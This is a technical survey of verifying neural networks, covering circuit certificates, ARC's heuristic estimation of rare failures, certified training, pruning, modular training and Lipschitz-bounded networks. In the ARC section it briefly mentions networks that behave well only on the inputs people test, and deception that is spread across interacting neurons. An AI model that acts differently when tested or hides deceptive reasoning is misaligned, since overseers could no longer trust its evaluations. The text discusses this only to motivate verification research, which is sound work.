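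Small circuits are easier to understand, but deleting components one by one may not find the smallest one. Suppose a network combines three parts, one that computes the right answer and two that cancel each other. Deleting either of the cancelling parts alone breaks the circuit, so deleting parts one by one may keep all three, even though deleting both cancelling parts would do no harm. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. They also give conditions that ensure this property, such as certifying both guarantees together.

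The drawback of compositional verification is the size of its proofs. Each attempt to show that a part is faithful involves the full network plus a copy of the part, which is more than monolithic verification has to handle, and the search needs about one attempt per component. The method therefore can't be used on networks that are too large to verify whole, but it could help with later proofs. If the circuit is always within δ of the network in some region, then any property proved of the circuit there with a margin of δ also holds for the network, so one certificate could serve many properties. The experiments measure the faithfulness and size of the circuits, not how much computation later proofs take.

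*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full-network proof by instead guaranteeing that a circuit would stay the same after a few changes to the example inputs used to find it. The method runs an existing circuit search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps a component only if it appears in a large enough share of the runs. If each run drops every example with probability 0.9, and a component must appear in more than 90% of the runs, the decision is stable under any four insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples. This works for GPT-2 and large image classifiers because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the search works. But a stable circuit may still disagree with its network on a new input, so this certificate can't replace the one from Hadad and colleagues.

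### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way past compounding errors is to stop requiring worst-case guarantees. They cite *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by presuming that its ingredients are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether a general method could do this systematically. Unlike a correct proof, such a heuristic argument gives a best estimate that new information can change.

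In the example with 100 error weights, presuming that the signs are unrelated gives an error of about 1 at every step, which is the typical result. But if someone chose the signs so that they lined up, this estimate would be too low by a factor of 10 after one step and 10,000 after four. A proof rules out this case, while a heuristic argument rests on the presumption that it doesn't occur.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads and which funded the study of compact proofs, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It is mainly interested in rare disasters, which testing is unlikely to reveal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a disaster that requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the disaster has a probability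 of 10^−18. Observing it directly would take about 10^18 random inputs, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate that assumes independence.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose an explanation of a network predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 random inputs. An estimate based on sampling would be near 1. A mechanistic estimate adjusts for only those 100 inputs and stays near 0 until someone explains the pattern. This rule guards against a network that behaves well only on the kinds of inputs that people test, though it seems unreasonable for a harmless network.

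The most concrete result so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network over random inputs without running the network. They summarize each layer by estimating the mean of every neuron, how pairs of neurons vary together and, in the more accurate versions, similar quantities for groups of three or four. They derive each layer's summary from the previous one. The summaries act as interface conditions, except that they approximate the hidden values instead of defining a set that contains them all.

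With 256 neurons per layer and the same compute, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the versions that track groups of four did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, sampling takes longer by a factor proportional to the width. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. It bounds the average error over random networks, so it does not guarantee a small error on any particular one.

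The advantage was clearest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability is below about 1 in 5,695. Their estimates had errors under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

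Trained networks are harder, because training creates the connections that the presumption of independence ignores. ARC proposes giving the estimator an explanation of those connections. It conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than the network itself, that makes a mechanistic estimate at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute. People may not be able to read the explanation, and the estimator needn't be able to check it. A compact proof, by contrast, stays valid even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

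The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to collect the explanation while the network trains. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives a reason from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be obscured in this way, someone would have to follow how their structure formed during training to explain the network.

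The same overview explains why cutting a network into simple pieces is not enough. No single neuron can be deceptive, so checking each one separately would miss deception that lies in how the neurons interact. ARC therefore looks for pieces that are also unrelated to one another, so that their errors can't combine in a coordinated way. The overview acknowledges that an estimate built on false presumptions can perform terribly, and that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate.

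In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every surprising behaviour of a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

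## Can training make a network easier to verify in pieces?

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, and one may be much easier to verify. Ordinary training doesn't favour the easier weights, but an extra term in the training loss can, without changing the architecture. Some such terms make the whole verification problem smaller, for example by leaving fewer unstable ReLUs, and so help any verifier. Verifying the network block by block also requires interface conditions that are both short and precise, which is harder to train for.

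### Training on interval bounds

The usual training loss for a classifier depends on the leads of the correct class, meaning the amounts by which its score exceeds each of the other scores. For leads m1, m2 and so on, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m1) + e^(−m2) + …),

which is close to 0 when every lead is large. Interval-bound training uses the same formula but inserts the smallest leads that interval bounds allow for any permitted perturbation of the training image. If this loss falls below ln 2, about 0.69, every lead must be positive, and the bounds have proved the image robust.

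The bounds take only about twice as much computation as running the network. A layer with weights W and biases b turns a box with centre c and radius r into a box with centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU acts on the upper and lower limits separately. Training can then adjust the weights by ordinary gradient descent.

Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons compute ax and bx, and the lead of the correct class is 3 + ax − bx. (This example leaves out the ReLUs.)

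| a and b | True smallest lead | Smallest lead by intervals | Ordinary loss at x = 0 | Interval loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.05 | 2.13 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Both rows compute 3 + x, so the ordinary loss is the same for both. In the first row the two neurons mostly cancel, but interval bounds don't account for this. The interval lower bound on the lead is 3 − |a| − |b|, so training to increase it shrinks weights that cancel each other.

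*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect for linear layers. If two layers have weights W1 and W2 and the input box has radius ε, the smallest box around the true outputs has radius |W2W1|ε, while layer-by-layer intervals give |W2||W1|ε. The paper calls the ratio of the first radius to the second tightness. It is 1 when intervals are exact and near 0 when they are very loose. For two rotations by 45° it is 1/2, and for the twenty rotations it is 1/1,024.

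Tightness is 1 exactly when, for each input and each output, all the paths between them through hidden neurons have the same sign. In the example, the paths have strengths a and −b, so 3 and −2 violate this condition because their signs differ. The condition is very restrictive. If no weight is zero, the signs in one row and one column of W2W1 determine all the others, so with ten inputs and ten outputs, training can set only 19 of the 100 signs freely. Mao and colleagues think this restriction is why interval training reduces accuracy.

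Random starting weights are far from satisfying the condition. Two linear layers with 500 neurons between them have an expected tightness of about 0.056, so the interval bounds are about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the weights, reducing the extra loss caused by the perturbation does not lower tightness. They also measured tightness on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training as the comparison. Adversarial training uses the worst perturbations an attack can find and no bounds.

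| Training | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 |
| interval bounds | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 |
| adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 |
| interval bounds | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 |

With a tightness of 0.977, layer-by-layer boxes are only about 2% wider than the best possible box. CoVeNN's interface condition, a list of ranges, would therefore lose very little precision wherever the network was cut. This is an inference, since the experiments used a verifier that analyses the whole network. The tightness figures describe perturbations too small to switch any ReLU. In a check on a small network, they were within 0.5% of the exact values for perturbations up to the size used in training, and differed by 2.2% at twice that size.

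Interval training makes some ways of choosing a cut less attractive. Suppose images have very many pixels but vary in only 100 independent directions. A linear layer with 100 neurons can then compress every image, and the next layer can restore it exactly. But if the directions are random, the smallest box around the restored values is about 8 times as wide as the original box, and also using a box at the narrow layer makes the final box about 64 times as wide. A narrow layer therefore gives a short interface condition but not necessarily a precise one, which matters for CoVeNN's rule of cutting where the fewest values cross. Mao and colleagues found that wider networks generally did better under interval training, while accuracy peaked at seven layers and was lower in deeper networks.

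### Why tighter bounds often train worse

Training with interval bounds can produce a network that is certifiable on more images than training with tighter relaxations, even though interval bounds are the loosest of the common relaxations. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same network for handwritten digits with several relaxations and measured the share of images that could be certified for perturbations of 0.3 per pixel. The share was 86.8% with interval bounds, 70.2% with DeepPoly and 69.8% with zonotopes.

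They also prove that if one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, the best weights for the first certify at least as many images as the best weights for the second. One of the relaxations they tried is always at least as tight as intervals, yet training with it reached only 83.7%, so gradient descent must not be finding the best weights.

One cause is that the bounds can jump. DeepPoly bounds an unstable ReLU from below with one of two lines, and a tiny change in a weight can switch it from one to the other. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with one neuron, ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable parameter. The neuron's true minimum is 1 for any w between −1 and 1. DeepPoly's lower bound is 1 when w is between −1 and 0, but w when w is between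 0 and 1. Suppose w starts at 0.1 and a higher bound would reduce the loss. Gradient descent would then increase w, although lowering it to 0 would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1. Interval bounds give 1 for every w between −1 and 1.

Jovanović and colleagues name a second cause, sensitivity, meaning that the loss changes irregularly as the weights change. They tried modifying the relaxations to remove these faults, but fixing one often made another worse.

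Balauca and colleagues instead average the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps. In their main illustration, this raised certified accuracy for DeepPoly training from 90.0% to 91.9%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary interval training. The random changes must be large enough to remove bad local minima, but not so large that they flatten the loss and remove the useful minimum too.

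Better methods for training on tighter relaxations wouldn't necessarily help a verifier that works in blocks, because a network trained on DeepPoly may rely on relationships between neurons that a list of ranges can't represent.

### Smaller boxes

The methods that replaced pure interval training relax it in another way. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging perturbation, draws a small box around it inside the permitted region, and computes interval bounds for that box only. This becomes interval training if the box fills the region and adversarial training if the box shrinks to a point. The resulting loss isn't a valid bound on the worst case, but it doesn't have to be, because a verifier checks the network after training. MTL-IBP instead takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the adversarial loss.

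On the small CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, Mao and colleagues measured an ordinary accuracy of 75.6% and a certified accuracy of 57.7% for SABR, against 63.0% and 51.3% for interval training. Tightness was 0.803 with interval training but only 0.182 with SABR, so SABR's layer-by-layer boxes were more than five times as wide as necessary. At 8/255, SABR's tightness was still 0.950. So at 2/255 SABR gained accuracy by giving up much of the tightness that would make the network easy to verify in pieces, and a strong verifier compensated by analysing the network as a whole.

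Another method, TAPS, divides the network during training. It computes interval bounds for the first layers, then runs an attack inside the resulting box to search for the worst values for the remaining layers. The box serves as an interface condition between the two parts, but only during training.

### Ordinary and certified accuracy in 2026

All these methods trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and their settings determine the balance. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) therefore argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that comparing methods at one setting each is misleading. They automatically tuned each method for both accuracies at once, using 300 training runs per method on each benchmark, and found that earlier researchers had often tuned their methods poorly.

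Two other recent methods train a student network to imitate a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already been adversarially trained. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the student to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities. Both methods add interval bounds to the loss.

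The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy. TinyImageNet is a larger dataset with 200 classes. The first row shows results published in 2021, for comparison.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| interval bounds, 2021 | 66.8 / 52.9 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 25.9 / 17.9 |
| interval bounds, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
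| SABR, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| teacher's hidden values, De Palma | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
| teacher's probabilities, Melis and colleagues | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

For the smaller perturbations, certified accuracy has improved by more than 10 points since 2021. At 8/255 it has risen by less than one point, and most of the progress there has been in ordinary accuracy. SortNet, a network with a special architecture, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255. This suggests that the limit is partly due to the use of ordinary ReLU networks.

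Small differences between the rows mean little. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of tuning on the test images, which inflates the scores. When they tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. De Palma's figures are averages over six training runs. Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy on TinyImageNet among the methods they compare, but the retuned MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy 2.5 points higher, with almost the same ordinary accuracy.

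The teachers show that a network can resist attacks on many images that a verifier cannot certify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's teacher resisted a strong set of attacks on 73.3% of the test images, but a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. The student resisted the attacks on 70.7% of the test images, and the verifier could certify 64.4% of the same 500.

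These networks have only seven layers, but verifying them still takes a long time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, verifying the chosen MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which settings came out best. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want researchers to aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of raising certified accuracy through ever longer searches. Training for tightness at every layer would fit that aim, but it also reduces ordinary accuracy the most.

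### Fewer unstable ReLUs

Branch and bound has to split only unstable ReLUs, so another option is to penalise them directly. In 2018, Kai Xiao and colleagues proposed a penalty for each ReLU based on the bounds l and u on its input:

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative exactly when the bounds have opposite signs, which is when the ReLU is unstable.

| l | u | State | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
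| −1 | 2 | unstable | 0.76 |
| −0.1 | 3 | unstable | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2 | always on | −0.96 |
| −10 | 10 | unstable | 1.00 |

For the first neuron, raising l from −1 to 0 would lower the penalty from 0.76 to −0.76, so gradient descent has a clear direction to follow. For the last neuron, the penalty is almost flat, because tanh barely changes for large negative inputs. The penalty therefore works best when the bounds are already fairly tight. Interval training also tends to reduce the number of unstable neurons, because narrower ranges are less likely to include 0. Mao and colleagues put the share of unstable neurons at only about 1% for the networks and perturbation sizes that researchers usually study.

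Stable ReLUs shorten the search but don't make boxes at a cut more precise. In the twenty rotations, for example, every ReLU is stable, but interval conditions at every layer are still far too loose. Stability helps more when the interface condition is an on/off pattern, as in Gopinath and colleagues' ACAS Xu proof.

### Pruning before verification

Pruning removes parts of a trained network that contribute little to its accuracy, usually followed by more training to recover what was lost. *Verification of Neural Networks: Enhancing Scalability through Pruning* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) tested three verifiers on whether small perturbations could change a digit classifier's answer. Each verifier had ten minutes per problem, with 19 problems for Marabou and 20 for each of the others.

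| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Marabou | MIPVerify | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| 75% of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 18 | 16 | 20 |

The network with fewer neurons was easier to verify even though it kept almost twice as many weights. This fits how exact verifiers work, since removing a neuron removes a possible split, while removing a weight simplifies the arithmetic. But when ERAN computed bounds without an exact search, the network with fewer weights took less time (0.23 seconds against 0.40).

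Pruning has to be drastic to make a difference. Pruning half the neurons from a network twice as large left 111, and the three verifiers together solved one problem. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, so the counts of solved problems mainly show the relative effect of removing weights and neurons.

Pruning can also leave a network with fewer true properties to prove. In the table's third row, the share of test images on which the network withstood a simple attack fell from 32% to 17%. Guidotti and colleagues suggest adding robust training to the pipeline. Certified training already includes a mild form of pruning, because current methods penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives many weights towards 0.

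Pruning makes the whole verification problem smaller, and any benefit to a block-by-block proof is a by-product. A proof that splits the network at a pruned layer has fewer ranges to record, but nothing in the pruning method makes those ranges more precise.

### Training for modules

Modular training aims to give a network separate parts. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, present a method called MODA that trains an image classifier so that each class uses its own small set of neurons. It adds three penalties to the usual loss:

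- Images of the same class should activate similar neurons.
- Images of different classes should activate different neurons.
- Each image should activate few neurons.

MODA compares two images by computing the cosine of the angle between their lists of neuron values in a layer. For example, the lists (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) have a cosine of 0.2, and lists with no active neuron in common have a cosine of 0. After training, the module for a class consists of the neurons that are active on at least 90% of that class's training images.

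For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the average module contained 2.7% of the network's weights, and each pair of modules shared an average of 1.4% of the network's weights. Ngo and colleagues then combined modules into smaller classifiers for subsets of the ten classes. Without further training, these classifiers averaged 94.5% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for a normally trained network on the same subsets. An earlier modular training method reached 47.9% under the same conditions. Results varied with the architecture, and for ResNet18 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the average module contained 23% of the weights.

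The overlap looks small because it is given as a share of the whole network. As a share of the weights that either module uses, it is 1.4 / (2.7 + 2.7 − 1.4), or about 35%, which is close to the 36% that Lee and colleagues found for their decomposed text classifier. Two modules share more than 99% of the weights in the first three convolutional layers but less than 0.15% in the last three, so the network is roughly a common trunk with a separate branch for each class.

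This structure suggests an interface between the trunk and the branches. One proof could establish a condition on the trunk's output, and a small proof for each branch could then use that condition to compare the class's score with a threshold, as with Lee and colleagues' components. The three questions Ngo and colleagues set out to answer concern reusing modules, the effectiveness of the training and the choice of settings, not whether this approach would reduce the total work.

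In VGG16, modular training saves most in the late layers, which hold most of the weights, but the early layers hold most of the ReLUs. In the standard layout for images 32 pixels wide, the first three convolutional layers have about 164,000 ReLUs, the last three about 6,000, and all thirteen together about 276,000. Unless nearly all the early ReLUs are stable, the trunk could remain almost as hard to verify as the undivided network.

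Under the 90% rule, a class's module leaves out a neuron that is active on 80% of the class's images. A perturbed image might activate that neuron strongly, so a proof about the modules wouldn't cover the original network.

A training penalty can target the weights between neurons instead of the neurons' activity. A clusterability penalty assigns the neurons to groups and penalizes each weight that connects two groups. If all those weights reach exactly 0, the groups no longer interact, and a condition on one group need not mention the others. Small nonzero weights can still matter in a proof. For example, if 100 neurons from other groups feed into a neuron, each with a weight of 0.01 and a value between 0 and 1, together they can shift its input by up to 1. If the proof for that neuron's group has a margin below 1, it also needs a condition on the other groups. An engineer can avoid this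 by setting the small weights to 0 before verification, provided the system then runs the altered network.

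## Which layers have guarantees that survive composition?

A training penalty only encourages a property, so a verifier still has to check the finished network. An engineer can instead build each layer to have the property for any weights. If composition also preserves the property, the whole network has it at any depth, without a search for interface conditions. Monotonicity and limits on how much a function can stretch distances both behave this way.

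### Multiplying Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f), is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If f at most doubles distances and g at most triples them, then applying f and then g multiplies them by at most six. In general,

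Lip(g after f) ≤ Lip(g) × Lip(f).

Composing Lipschitz bounds applies the assume-guarantee rule with a short interface condition, that the values in the two runs are at most r apart. The condition uses only the number r, however many neurons cross the cut. A ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector, since the bias cancels when one run is subtracted from the other. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound L for the whole network.

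The bound turns a classifier's scores into a certificate. If a perturbation has length at most r, the list of scores moves by at most L·r. The lead of the winning score over another score shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2 times the distance moved. The answer therefore can't change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

lead / (√2 · L).

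Suppose the scores are 5.0, 3.5 and 0.2, and L = 2. The lead is 1.5, so the certified radius is 1.5/2.83 = 0.53. A perturbation of length 0.5 moves the scores by at most 1.0 and reduces the lead by at most 1.41. The top score therefore stays ahead by at least 0.09.

Once L is known, the certificate takes one run of the network and a division, with no need for branch and bound.

The argument is simple enough for a computer to check in full. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier written in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks proofs about the program. The proof starts from the last layer and shows that multiplying in the constant of each preceding layer keeps the bound valid.

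Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those of the next, which leaves the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. A bug in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues made it compute far too small a constant for the altered network. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% for perturbations of length 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. The earlier certifier also estimated each layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below, which can overstate the certified radius even without a bug.

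### Why the rule is weak for ordinary networks

Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 0.1, written diag(2, 0.1), and the next layer is diag(0.1, 2). Each has Lipschitz constant 2, so the product bound is 4. But the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches. Together they multiply both inputs by 0.2, so the true constant is 0.2 and the bound is 20 times too large. For ten such pairs, the bound is too large by a factor of 20^10, or about 10^13.

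The interface condition gives the distance between two runs but not the direction in which they differ. Interval bounds lose different information, so the two methods can fail on different networks. Interval bounds failed on the twenty rotations, but the product bound is exact there because every layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

Loose bounds are only part of the problem, because ordinary networks also have large Lipschitz constants. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), the lead of a ResNet-56 was 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 photograph and fell to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. The network's true constant must therefore be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 100, and even a perfect estimate of it could not certify a radius above 0.07. A network built to have constant 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 at the same photograph.

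### Layers that never stretch

If every layer has constant at most 1, the product is at most 1 at any depth. Dividing each weight matrix by its own constant ensures this. In the example, the layers become diag(1, 0.05) and diag(0.05, 1), and the product bound falls to 1. But a useful layer must also avoid shrinking its input, and these two layers together multiply everything by 0.05, so the scores hardly respond to the input and the leads are tiny.

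Orthogonal matrices do both, since they preserve the length of every vector. Rotations and reflections are examples. Training can't adjust the entries of such a matrix freely, because almost any change would break the property, so researchers let training adjust something else:

- *Exponentials.* Take any square matrix θ, subtract its transpose, and apply the matrix exponential. The result is always orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 matrix it is a rotation, and the angle is the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ. Training can change θ as it likes.
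- *Rescaling.* Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, divide each column of the weight matrix W by a number computed from WᵀW, the table of products between columns. If W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), that table has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Its row sums are 2 and 3, so the columns are divided by √2 and √3. The new matrix has constant exactly 1, though it shrinks one direction to 0.41 of its length. This takes little computation, and training tends to bring the matrices close to orthogonal.
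- *Moving along the orthogonal matrices.* Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start with an orthogonal matrix and multiply it at every training step by another that is close to the identity. The result stays orthogonal apart from small numerical errors, which they remove once per pass through the data.

Image networks also need layers that combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all lengths only if it shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore drops convolutions and shifts some channels by one position in each direction, then mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It also replaces ReLU, which shortens a vector whenever it sets a negative entry to zero, with the absolute value on three quarters of the channels.

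### Accuracy and size in 2026

The standard test size for these networks is a perturbation of length 36/255, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. It can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a step each. The earlier results for interval-bound training were for perturbations that could change every value by up to 2 or 8 steps at once. At 2 steps, neither set of perturbations contains the other, so the percentages are not comparable.

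Hu and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10. "Extra images" means that the training set included pictures from an image generator. Cayley layers are another way of writing orthogonal matrices, and BRONet uses reflections.

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
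| Rescaled columns, 2022 | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the best network's ordinary accuracy is a few points below that of unconstrained networks, which exceed 95%. The gap is much larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches 57.0% ordinary accuracy there, while unconstrained classifiers have long exceeded 80%. Its certified accuracy is 41.2% for perturbations of length 36/255. Training the same design for perturbations of length 1 lowers its ordinary accuracy to 41.0% and gives a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with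 14.2% for the previous best network in the comparison.

Size accounts for less of the progress than the parameter counts suggest. A BRONet with 86 million parameters, trained with extra images, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.7% on ImageNet at radius 36/255, half a percentage point below a LipNeXt that is 23 times as large but was trained without extra images.

In principle, the constraint need not reduce accuracy. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by the same number doesn't change which is highest, so any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant has an equally accurate version with constant 1. The constraint does limit how far the highest score can lead the others. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) argues that such networks are expressive and that the settings of the training loss control the balance between accuracy and robustness. In practice, however, *Limitations of the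 Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) and *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) both observed that the networks had trouble fitting even their training images. LipNeXt seems to have overcome this problem on small datasets. When Hu and colleagues enlarged it further without extra images, ordinary accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to overfitting.

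*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that Lipschitz-based certificates must miss some robust inputs on piecewise-linear networks, however well the network is trained and even if the Lipschitz constant is exact. The inputs that just qualify for a given radius lie on a line where the top class's lead over the runner-up is constant. In a piecewise-linear network, that line is made of straight segments, so it can't exactly follow the arc of points at a fixed distance from a corner of the decision boundary.

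The low-precision arithmetic that makes the largest networks practical also weakens their guarantee. Each of LipNeXt's 32 blocks multiplies by three orthogonal matrices. If rounding gave each of these 96 matrices a Lipschitz constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the constants would multiply to 1.10, and the certifier would overstate every radius by 10%. Brau and colleagues point out that the constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not only on the final check.

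### Bounding a network that already exists

Most trained networks have no such layers, but one can still improve on the product rule. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) obtains tighter constants by analysing how layers interact. Another standard method, LipSDP, tests one large matrix covering the whole network, but this test takes too long for deep networks.

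*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) splits that test into a sequence of tests, each about the size of one layer. The large matrix passes if and only if all the small ones do. Each step gives the next a matrix describing an ellipsoid that contains every difference two inputs a distance r apart can cause at that layer. The product rule gives the next layer only the radius of a ball.

Their formulas can be worked by hand for diag(2, 0.1) followed by diag(0.1, 2), with a ReLU in between and r = 1:

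| Method | Shape after the first layer | Bound on the constant |
|---|---|---|
| product rule | circle of radius 2 | 4 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | ellipse with half-widths 2 and 1.42 | 2.83 |
| ECLipsE | ellipse with half-widths 2 and 0.1 | 0.2 |

ECLipsE finds the exact answer because it solves a small optimisation problem that takes the next layer's weights into account. The fast version uses a formula that ignores them. Neither accounts for layers beyond that, so on a deep network the ellipses may not be the best ones for the final bound.

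On random networks with 80 neurons per layer, neither version of LipSDP finished within 15 minutes at 30 or 50 layers. ECLipsE's running time grows only linearly with depth, and its bounds were close to LipSDP's wherever both finished. ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks. At 50 layers, it exceeded a 30-minute limit once layers had 300 neurons, while its fast version handled 1,000 neurons per layer in 16 seconds. The only trained networks in the study had three layers and classified handwritten digits, so the evidence on depth comes from networks with random weights.

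Even a tight bound on a network's Lipschitz constant certifies very little if the network is steep. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) therefore bounds the constant only near a chosen input. At each layer, the bound on the preceding layers limits the range of each neuron's input, which limits the slope of its activation function. The slope of tanh, for example, can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but it stays between 0.07 and 0.42 if the neuron's input stays between 1 and 2. The method can also bound a chosen run of layers, or the effect of some inputs on some outputs, which a proof about one block needs.

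Such conditions can also guide training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) replaces a single condition on the whole network with smaller layer-by-layer conditions in the training objective.

### Monotone networks

A function is non-decreasing if raising any of its inputs never lowers any of its outputs. Engineers sometimes want this property, for example so that a higher income never lowers a credit score. If f and g are both non-decreasing, so is g(f(x)). Linear layers with no negative weights and ReLU layers are non-decreasing, so a network built only from these layers is non-decreasing at any depth.

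Two runs then give the exact range of each output over a box, one with every input at its lower limit and one with every input at its upper limit. For ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the runs give 0 and 2. Interval bounds give the same result, because in a monotone network every neuron reaches its maximum at the same input, unlike the two neurons in the absolute-value example.

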